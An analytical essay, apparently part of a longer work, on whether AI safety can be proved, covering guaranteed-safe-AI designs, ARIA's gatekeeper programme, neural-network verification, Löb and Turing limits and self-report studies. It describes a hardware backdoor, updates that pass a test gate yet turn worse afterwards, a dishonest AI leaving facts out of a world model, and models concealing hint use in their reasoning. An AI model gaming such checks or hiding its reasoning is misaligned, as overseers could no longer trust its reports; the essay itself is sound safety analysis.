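According to Tegmark and Omohundro, anyone who wants to be sure that their AGI never invents bioweapons must make this a requirement and run only versions that provably obey it. This engineering rule applies the certainty-based standard. Elsewhere they ask for less, in a research challenge to develop proofs that the probability of a bad outcome is below a stated limit.

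### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, 2024) generalizes the idea. A guaranteed safe system combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, including the effects of its actions. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, or other evidence that people can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

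An incubator in the laboratory can illustrate how these fit together. The AI controls the heater, and x is the number of degrees by which the temperature differs from its target. The world model states that one minute later the difference will be

x′ = 0.8x + d,

where d, the effect of draughts and door openings, is always between −1 and 1. The specification requires x to stay between −5 and 5. To verify this, assume that x is in that range now. Then 0.8x is between −4 and 4, and adding d gives a result between −5 and 5. An incubator that starts in the permitted range therefore stays in it for every later minute.

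The range from −5 to 5 works as a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but makes a property easy to check. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann proposes training neural networks to find certificates for systems too complicated to analyse by hand, and using a small trusted checker to confirm them.

Suppose a technician props the door open on a cold morning and d falls to −3. If x was −5, it drops to −7, and the cells in the incubator may die. The proof is still correct, but it covers only draughts of up to one degree a minute, and this draught was stronger.

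Above some threshold of risk or capability, Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to supply evidence that justifies "high confidence", though not complete certainty, in the system's safety. The specification can also involve probabilities. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

### Where the British programme stands

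Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is an attempt to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple launched it with a plan published in early 2024. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before letting them take effect.

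Much of the plan has since changed. In late 2025 the programme stopped a competition for teams to develop specialised machine-learning systems. The reason, ARIA (2025) said in an interview, was that general AI models would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

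ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a total budget of £59 million, according to its web page. The agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code in Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA does not attribute any of these changes to a failure of the mathematics. However, it had worked on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and one of its reasons for the changes is that it now considers this hypothesis false. This weakens the original plan, because a gatekeeper protects the public only from AI systems that have to pass through it.

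Cybersecurity is also where proof has its best record. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The systems attacked included a manned helicopter. The new projects may extend that record considerably, but they will not show whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a biology laboratory.

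### Does a missing proof mean that there is a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to support their claim that proof is the only safe path. By this theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They add that even the largest computer has only finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI "may well" find it.

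A model, in Gödel's sense, is any possible situation in which all the axioms hold. A property that can't be proved from the axioms fails in at least one model, but that model need not be the actual situation. Suppose the incubator's engineers had forgotten to limit d. Nobody could then prove that the temperature stays in range, because the axioms would allow a draught of −3. Yet the building might be so well insulated that no draught ever exceeds half a degree. In that case the cells would be in no danger, and the proof would be missing only because the engineers' description was incomplete.

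The finite-state argument closes this gap for a machine that the engineers have described completely. If such a machine can reach a forbidden state, some sequence of inputs leads there. If it cannot, a complete list of the states it can reach proves that it is safe, because none of them is forbidden.

The list may be far too long for anyone to write. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Engineers therefore look for proofs that are short because they exploit the structure of a design, as the incubator proof does, but a safe system may not have a short proof. An owner who searches for a proof and finds none cannot tell whether her system has a flaw or is safe but would take too long to prove so in writing.

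Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems from parts that are easy to verify separately, so that each proof is shorter and easier to find. If each extra step doubles the number of candidate proofs, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-step proofs have about two million between them. The owner would also refuse to run any system that hasn't been proved safe. This would exclude some safe systems, which may be reasonable when the alternative is risking a pathogen.

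The proposed safeguards also rely partly on flaws being too hard for an adversary to find, rather than on proof that no flaws exist. Provable contracts would use cryptographic signatures, which an attacker could forge by guessing the secret key. Trying every possible 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Cryptographers assume that there is no fast shortcut, but they have not proved it.

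Attackers can also do things that the description leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door into the system. A proof about the chip's intended design remains valid, because that design has no such capacitor. Tegmark and Omohundro propose protected manufacturing, chips that are easier to inspect, and sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys.

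These are sensible precautions, but each requires its own model of what an attacker can do, which adds to the trusted base. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, and that self-destructing components would give attackers a way to disable equipment.

The completeness theorem therefore does not show that every unproved system is dangerous in practice. Proof still has an advantage when a complete description is available, because it covers every input. Random testing will probably miss a flaw that affects one input in a trillion, but an adversary may be looking for that input. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can do what is impossible, but a proof shows only that an action is impossible under the engineers' description of the laboratory, which may not match the real one.

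### How to verify a neural network

A gatekeeper checks what an AI proposes to do, so the AI itself does not have to be verified. If a neural network directly controls equipment, however, engineers may want to prove something about the network.

Many networks repeat two simple operations. They multiply numbers by parameters and add up the results, and then they apply a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

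ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and the output

f(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

The specification requires the output never to exceed 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so a verifier works with ranges of values instead of testing each input. Since x and y are both between 0 and 1, x − y and y − x are both between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x) are both between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives an upper bound of 2 on the output.

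This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The true maximum is 1, because x − y and y − x are never both positive. The bound is higher because the calculation treats the two terms as unrelated. Failing to prove the specification this way does not show that the network violates it.

The proof splits the inputs into two cases. If x ≥ y, then y − x is at most 0, so the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. If y > x, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.

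Splitting takes far more computation for larger networks, because each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. A method called branch and bound reduces the work by splitting only the cases whose bounds are too loose for the proof and discarding the rest.

Verifiers can also replace the fixed ranges with straight-line bounds. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never greater than (z + 1)/2. Writing z for x − y, the output of the tiny network is at most

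(z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

The two z terms cancel, so the verifier computes the exact answer without splitting. Straight-line bounds keep some of the relationship between the terms, which interval bounds discard.

### What the verifiers can handle

The most successful tools combine straight-line bounds with branch and bound, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The annual competition tests verifiers on a common set of problems. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

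The table gives examples of the networks and properties in the competition.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label |
| Classifying small images with a transformer, the type of network behind language models | 68,000–76,000 | The same |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice follows stated rules over a range of situations |
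| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | All points in a region around known paraphrases get the same label |
| Certifying the safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Constraints hold in every state within set limits |
| Stabilising a simulated small drone | 275 | The drone returns to a stable position from a stated region |

The properties most like the owner's requirement describe what happens in a physical system over time, and they have been proved for some of the smallest networks. The property proved for the largest network is one of the narrowest. A typical proof covers slightly altered versions of one photograph and does not apply to any other photograph.

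The network with 138 million parameters was also the largest in the previous year's competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. Verification tools could do more than the competition shows, because the organisers restrict computing time and use modest hardware. But more computing power alone is unlikely to close a gap of that size, because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially.

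Guaranteeing robustness to larger changes also tends to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks with the same basic design, both trained to classify small images robustly. The first had to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. It classified 84% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could also prove robustness for 66%. For the second, which had to tolerate changes four times as large, these figures were 57% and 35%.

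Of these examples, the sentence classifier is the closest to a safeguard for a chatbot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network classifies. One version recognises when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier examines a box that contains the numbers for known paraphrases of a sentence. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

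The verifiers must also be trusted, and they have made mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, while the winner gave one. When a tool claims that a property holds, the organisers do not yet require a proof that a separate checker could confirm, although they hope to eventually. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a verdict close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

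On this evidence, the owner cannot expect a direct proof that a frontier model will never make a pathogen. The evidence counts less against Tegmark and Omohundro, who would leave the large network unverified and instead require proofs about its code and actions. But those proofs need a specification and a world model, which critics doubted anyone could supply.

### The dispute over world models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued, much as Fetzer had, that proofs about symbols do not provide strong guarantees about the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers may be able to prove that landing software meets its specification, but a safe landing also depends on the wind, the ground and the equipment.

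Dickson objects that nobody has a world model detailed enough for the most serious dangers from AI. Even a perfect model would not be enough, he adds, because predictions also require data about the initial state of the world. For example, predicting how a new virus would affect a particular person would require facts about that person's body that no instrument can currently collect in full.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar objection about biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would require a formal theory of what the sequence can do in a human body, which biologists do not have.

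Omohundro replied that engineers regularly build safe structures without predicting everything that happens inside them. To make a bridge safe, they use materials of known strength, limit the load and add a safety margin, without calculating the motion of every atom. He also argued that the difficulty of verifying arbitrary systems is irrelevant, because people can design new systems to be easy to verify. He proposed basing the necessary models on the known laws of physics.

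His reply works well for the incubator. The real temperature may follow a more complicated rule than x′ = 0.8x + d, but the proof still holds if the limits on d are wide enough to cover the difference. The owner can also make the incubator easier to analyse by buying thicker insulation, but she cannot redesign the human body for that purpose.

She could restrict the synthesiser to a list of sequences that biologists have studied, and prove that it makes nothing else. This guarantee would be useful, but it would show only that the machine follows the list. Her confidence that the listed sequences are harmless would still rest on the biologists' experience with them. Her AI also could not make anything new, which may be what she wanted it for.

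Proving that a system resists attack is also much easier than proving that it will never harm anything else. The AI might, for example, send an ordinary order to a supplier whose software has an undiscovered bug, which then causes the supplier to ship a dangerous organism. The order would satisfy any specification the owner was likely to write. To rule out such accidents by proof, she would need a world model that included the software of every company the AI deals with.

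Omohundro's aim is narrower than this example requires. He wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware against AI attacks by proving that specified kinds of adversary cannot break them. Under his approach, the supplier should verify its own software. That would help, but an AI might still act through equipment outside the protected network. Omohundro expects the greatest danger during the transition, before all AI systems run on verified infrastructure.

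David Manheim, who works on AI risk, suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" for what such methods can offer, with self-driving cars as an example. A proof might show that a car never causes a collision as long as its brakes and sensors work within stated limits and the road is no more slippery than assumed. The car could still crash on unexpected ice, but its engineers would know which conditions they were relying on and could concentrate on checking those.

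Some of this checking can happen while the system runs. Ammann proposes software that compares new observations with the world model and reports any conflict. In the incubator, a reading of −7 would show that an assumption had failed, and a simple backup controller could take over. This protects the cells if the temperature sensor is working and the backup responds in time. Monitoring is much less useful if it detects a failure only after a pathogen has left the building.

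Stating the assumptions also lets the owner estimate how confident she can be. If a proof depends on ten independent assumptions and she is 99% sure of each, she can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true. Manheim's phrase is accurate, but it describes something weaker than the certainty-based standard requires.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), to which Tegmark contributed, treats strong guarantees for large general-purpose AI systems as a research goal that current methods cannot yet achieve. Supporters and critics of proof therefore largely agree on what is possible now, but disagree about how far better models and AI-written proofs can extend these methods, and whether this can happen before much more dangerous systems arrive.

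Ammann proposes that AI should also help people write and examine the specifications and assumptions, but acknowledges that its usefulness depends partly on how aligned and reliable it is. If a dishonest AI helps write the world model and leaves out the open door, a proof checker will not detect the omission.

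## Whether any agent can be certain of another, or of itself

The obstacles to proof so far have been practical, such as inadequate world models and networks too large to verify. Some researchers think that the mathematics of computation also rules out certainty about any sufficiently capable AI, whatever tools engineers develop. Most of the theorems they cite are sound, but there is dispute about what they imply for a real system such as the AI in the laboratory.

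### What no checker can decide

Alan Turing proved the best known of these theorems in the 1930s. Suppose a checker could take any program and any input, and always report correctly whether the program will eventually stop, or halt. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of another program and uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if the checker reports that the program halts, and halts if the checker reports that the program runs forever.

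Now the customer gives D its own text as input. If the checker outputs that D halts, D runs forever, and if it outputs that D runs forever, D halts. Either output is wrong, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists therefore call the halting problem undecidable.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour, rather than its wording, that some programs have and others don't. One such property is never ordering a dangerous virus. To find out whether a program P halts, where P itself orders nothing, an engineer could write a new program that runs P and then orders the virus. The new program orders the virus if and only if P halts, so a checker that could always tell whether a program orders the virus would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

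Both theorems are about checkers that must answer correctly for every program. They don't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", or to one that handles only a limited class of programs. For example, a program that applies the Collatz rule to a number until it reaches 1 is only a few lines long, but nobody knows whether it halts for every starting number. If an engineer adds a counter that stops the program after 1,000 steps, it will certainly halt, and the proof takes one sentence. However, the program will then stop before reaching 1 for some numbers. With a limit of 100 steps, it would fail on 27, which needs 111.

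Rice's theorem means that the laboratory's owner cannot buy just any AI and count on a general method to determine afterwards whether it is safe. The theorem does not refute Omohundro, because he wants engineers to design new systems to be easy to verify.

### A program that does the opposite of what the AI predicts

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, derive a limit that applies even to an AI that may answer "don't know". They revised the paper for a 2026 conference, FORC. Their result depends on three definitions:

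- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes, but any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may rely on a proof, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

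They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once.

Suppose for simplicity that the AI, called A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The proof uses a program G that asks A whether G always halts. G can ask about itself because programs can reproduce their own text. G loops forever if A answers "yes" and stops at once if A answers anything else. The argument then has four steps.

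1. If A answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes".
2. If A answered "no", G would stop at once and the answer would again be false. An accurate A never answers "no" either.
3. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and G then halts.
4. Anyone who trusts A assumes that it is accurate, so they can follow these steps and conclude that G halts. They have solved a problem that A cannot.

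The full proof drops the simplifying assumptions. Its version of G examines a written record of A's computation instead of waiting for A's answer, so it works even if A sometimes runs forever or answers at random.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version about harm, in which a program calls A to check whether the program is harmless and does something harmful only if A returns "yes". An accurate A cannot approve the program, so the program never does harm. This assumes that A always finishes and does nothing harmful itself.

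The effect remains when the question is restricted to a limited running time. A needs almost T steps to determine whether a certain program halts within T steps, which could take a year, while the human proof is a paragraph long for every T.

### Whether the result binds people too

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of accuracy is far stricter than the ordinary one. Under it, a system that made one false claim in a trillion would not be accurate. They also define trust as an assumption that leaves no room for error, whereas people usually trust and rely on things despite some doubt. Together, these definitions resemble the certainty-based standard, applied to false claims instead of harms.

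A similar limit applies to an AI that is asked only for well-calibrated probabilities. Panigrahy and Sharan consider an AI that answers "halts" on some runs and abstains on others, and they treat the proportion of "halts" answers as its estimate of the probability that a program halts. The AI counts as calibrated if every estimate above zero is within 0.25 of the true probability. They then construct a program that repeatedly runs the AI on the question of whether that same program halts, and measures the proportion of "halts" answers. The program almost always runs forever if the AI answers "halts" on most runs, and almost always halts if it does so on only a few. The AI can therefore stay calibrated only by always abstaining, in which case the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

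Their definition of human-level reasoning is also so demanding that it would disqualify people, because a system fails if it leaves a single puzzle unsolved. For example, a machine could display the question "Will this machine stop?" to the laboratory's owner, with three buttons marked "yes", "no" and "don't know". The machine runs forever if she presses "yes" and stops if she presses either of the others. If she is determined never to give a false answer, she has to press "don't know", and a colleague who trusts her can predict that the machine will stop. The theorem does not formally cover her, because it requires A to be a program, but the puzzle works on her in the same way.

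She knows that the machine will stop once she has pressed "don't know", but she cannot give that answer on the machine's buttons without making it false. A capable AI might likewise work through all four steps of the argument about G. The theorem limits which answers A can give, and that limit need not come from a gap in A's understanding. A different AI could answer the question about G correctly, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that someone could then build a similar program around that AI.

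The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorems that human minds can do what no machine can, because people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. Panigrahy and Sharan do not make this stronger claim, and they mention a central objection to it, that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

The owner loses little in practice. If she runs only programs that an accurate AI has approved, she will never run G, but she has no use for it anyway. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs which consult the AI about themselves may become plausible as AI systems become more general. For example, an AI that reviews the laboratory's software might have to review software that calls the same AI. Even if an adversary wrote such a program, an accurate AI would abstain, and the owner could treat this as a refusal.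 Their theorem limits what an accurate AI can approve, but it doesn't make the approved programs any less safe.

### Claims based on complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that some safe behaviour contains too much information for any fixed verifier to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list can print them.

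Hasan encodes each decision by an AI as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must follow. The theorem is about statements of the form

x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n.

It assumes a proof system that proves only true statements, can express statements of this form, and has proofs that a computer can list one by one. For every large enough n, such a system proves no statement of this form.

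Suppose the system did prove, for some very large n, that a particular string has no description shorter than n. A program could then go through the list of proofs, stop at the first one of this kind and print the string it is about, x. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. So x would have a description much shorter than n, which contradicts the proof.

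From this, Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of all strings comply, which ensures that such decisions exist.

The conclusion does not follow, because even if the system cannot prove that x is complex, it may be very easy to prove that x complies. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in the 1970s that proving complexity is impossible beyond a certain limit. Suppose the policy requires the AI to set the incubator to between 36 and 38 degrees, and the input is a long recording of random sensor noise. The complexity of x may be huge, but a verifier only has to read the temperature setting. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, as in proof-carrying code. This is sensible, but it would be useless for complex decisions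 if nobody could prove that they comply.

Young (2025) claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that an AI cannot feasibly verify its own understanding of its rules. Young describes the proof there as ongoing work. The full version appeared in 2026 as *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*.

Young considers instructions that contain ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. For example, being helpful could mean providing what users ask for or serving their best interests. Being honest could mean not stating falsehoods or correcting misconceptions. Protecting privacy could mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. One constraint is that providing what users ask for requires a record of the conversation, so it can't be combined with not recording conversations.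 Another is that correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests, because users may not want to be corrected. The AI has to determine whether any combination of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

Each added term doubles the number of combinations, so three terms have eight and n terms have 2ⁿ. Young proves that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a set of instructions like these. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

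Young infers that an AI that responds quickly to a complicated set of rules cannot be fully verifying its interpretation of them. This is true of the hardest cases if, as is commonly believed, no algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly, but many sets of rules may be easy. Young replies that average difficulty is irrelevant to safety because attackers look for the hardest cases. However, the designers write the rules, and they could state which meanings they intend so that the AI could quickly check that these satisfy the constraints. Young also advises writing rules that depend less on one another.

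Solving Young's problem would not show that the AI had understood its rules. Five of the eight combinations in the example satisfy both constraints, so an AI could find one and still choose meanings that its designers did not intend. Young recognises this and conjectures that it is even harder to check that all valid interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety. A lawyer reading the same rules would face the same search, so the difficulty does not come from the AI examining itself.

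Young's other argument is that no specification can fully capture a concept like harm. Let O be the truth about what is harmful and I the specification. Young claims that

I(O; I) < H(O),

which means that the specification contains less information about harm than there is to know. But information theory guarantees only that it cannot contain more. To rule out equality, Young has to assume that the specification leaves something about harm open. That is plausible for "harm" in general, but it is an assumption about the concept and the formula does not establish it.

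### Why a system cannot vouch for itself

An AI that acted only on proofs would need a reason to believe that what it proves is true. Two theorems of logic limit the reasons it can give itself.

Let S be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Because proofs are finite strings of symbols that follow fixed rules, S can express statements about its own proofs, such as "S proves p". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that if S is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, S cannot prove that it is consistent.

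Löb's theorem (1955) is more general. If S proves "if S proves p, then p is true", then S proves p.

1. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if S proves L, then p".
2. Suppose S proves L. It then proves "if S proves L, then p". It also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. From these two results, S proves p.
3. The reasoning in step 2 is simple enough for S to carry out, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves p".
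4. Combining this with the initial assumption, S proves "if S proves L, then p".
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so S proves L and, by step 2, it proves p.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when p is "0 = 1". The statement "If S proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to a claim that S is consistent, so if S could prove it, S would also prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose the laboratory's AI reasons in S and tries to prove the principle "if I prove that a sample is harmless, it is harmless". If it could prove this in S for every sample, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove every sample harmless without examining any of them. If some samples were dangerous, S would then prove false statements, and the AI's proofs could not be trusted. An AI with a sound proof system can therefore prove the principle only for samples it can already prove harmless, and it doesn't need the principle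 for those.

This is a smaller loss than it may seem, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would therefore be no reason to believe that it is consistent, just as a witness's own word doesn't establish that he is honest. Mathematicians trust arithmetic because they understand what its axioms describe and because long use has produced no contradiction. A stronger system can prove that S is consistent, but that proof requires grounds for accepting the stronger system, and the regress of grounds begins again.

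The problem extends beyond machines that prove theorems to the logics of knowledge and belief that philosophers and game theorists use to model ideal reasoners, including human ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent when agents can form sentences that refer to themselves, and it proposes two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

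Löb's theorem can also help one agent become certain of another. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that play a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. One program, FairBot, reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends the approach to programs with limited memory and speed.

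Each FairBot can be logically certain of what the other will do, as long as it has read the code that the other actually runs and their proof system is sound. Humans can't give each other this kind of access. An AI company could let people read a neural network's parameters, but nobody can yet derive a comparable proof from them.

### Approving a successor

Self-trust becomes a more pressing problem when an AI can modify itself or build a successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that will build a successor only if they can prove that doing so meets their goals. A successor is useful mainly because it will do things its builder could not have worked out in advance. The builder therefore cannot check each future action and has to approve the successor's reasoning in general, by proving that whatever the successor proves safe really is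 safe.

If both agents reason in S, Löb's theorem prevents S from proving this principle. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, the builder can prove that its successor's system is consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. The successor would have to choose a still weaker system for the next agent, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this by describing two infinite sequences of agents. In each sequence, every agent can justify the next by proof, and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes instead that an agent should believe its logic is sound without proving it, and extend this belief to other agents that use the same logic. One objection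 is that adding this belief creates a new system, which assumes the old one is sound but still cannot prove its own soundness.

An agent that reasons with probabilities does not need a proof of its own reliability. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The probabilities work like market prices, and the method guarantees that no trader using an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner using this method learns to trust its future judgement. Roughly, if it supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 0.9, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.9 now. It also becomes increasingly confident that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction.

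These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the published method needs too much computation to be practical. They also offer high credences rather than certainty. But they show that reasonable self-trust is mathematically possible, even though Löb's theorem rules out a stricter kind.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study self-trust in agents that choose actions by their expected value. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify it. They sketch proofs that certain agents trust themselves, provided that agents' rewards depend only on what they do and not on how they think. For the more realistic type of agent, they also assume that its individual decisions fit together well. They criticise their own proof for this assumption, because it takes for granted that the agent considers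 its decisions good. An agent with harmful goals could also trust its later self as much as one with good goals.

The owner could require an outside gate, such as a set of tests, to approve every change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They construct an update that runs a copy of the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The problem remains even if the gate can decide partly at random, with an error rate of up to one in three, or if it only has to find one improvement among the updates the AI proposes.

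A cautious owner doesn't need the gate to accept every improvement. A gate that rejected all updates would never let a bad one through, and a more useful gate could approve only updates that come with a proof. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees return if engineers limit both the number of proposals and how long the gate runs each one, because the gate can then try them all. But the guarantees cover only performance during those limited runs. They construct a series of updates in which each scores better than the last on the limited test and worse on the true measure. In the laboratory, a gate that tested each version for one simulated month could approve a series of AIs in which each behaved better than the last during the month and was more dangerous afterwards.

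### What people and language models can report about themselves

Theorems about proof do not determine how well real agents know themselves. If people or AIs could accurately report why they act as they do, their reports would be useful evidence even without proof.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot identify what caused their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it.

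The study does not show that people know nothing about their own minds. Each shopper made only one choice, so none could have noticed a pattern that appears only across many people. Shoppers may also have known very well what they saw and which pair they preferred. Their errors were about why they preferred it. But the causes matter to the laboratory's owner, because she wants to predict what an agent will do in situations it has not yet faced.

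Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

With a language model, researchers can also change the internal activity that the model is supposed to report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model. He then added that pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated context and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings.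 It rarely reported an injected thought when there was none.

This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a fluent explanation, because the model could not have worked out the answer from the conversation. Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how self-knowledge can go wrong. He put an unrelated word into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and explain why it had chosen it.

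Later models may do better, but at a detection rate of 20%, a reassuring answer may be only weak evidence. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has tampered with her AI in this way. Suppose also that the AI would notice tampering 20% of the time, would never raise a false alarm, and reports honestly. If she asks and it reports nothing unusual, her estimate of that chance should fall only to about 44%. If it reports an injected thought, she has a strong reason to shut it down.

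## What physical law can rule out

If an AI's reports about itself are weak evidence, the laboratory's owner will want grounds for confidence that do not depend on the AI's honesty. Physical law is an attractive candidate because no agent can break it, whatever its intelligence or goals. If a law makes some harm impossible, nobody has to trust the AI not to cause it.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk about his plan with Omohundro, Tegmark (2023) argued that trying to avoid harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. He wanted proof in the strong sense of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics".

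The example in his talk showed something weaker. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. That is a theorem about arithmetic, and the laws of physics still allow a computer running the code to print a wrong sum, for instance if a memory cell loses its charge at the wrong moment.

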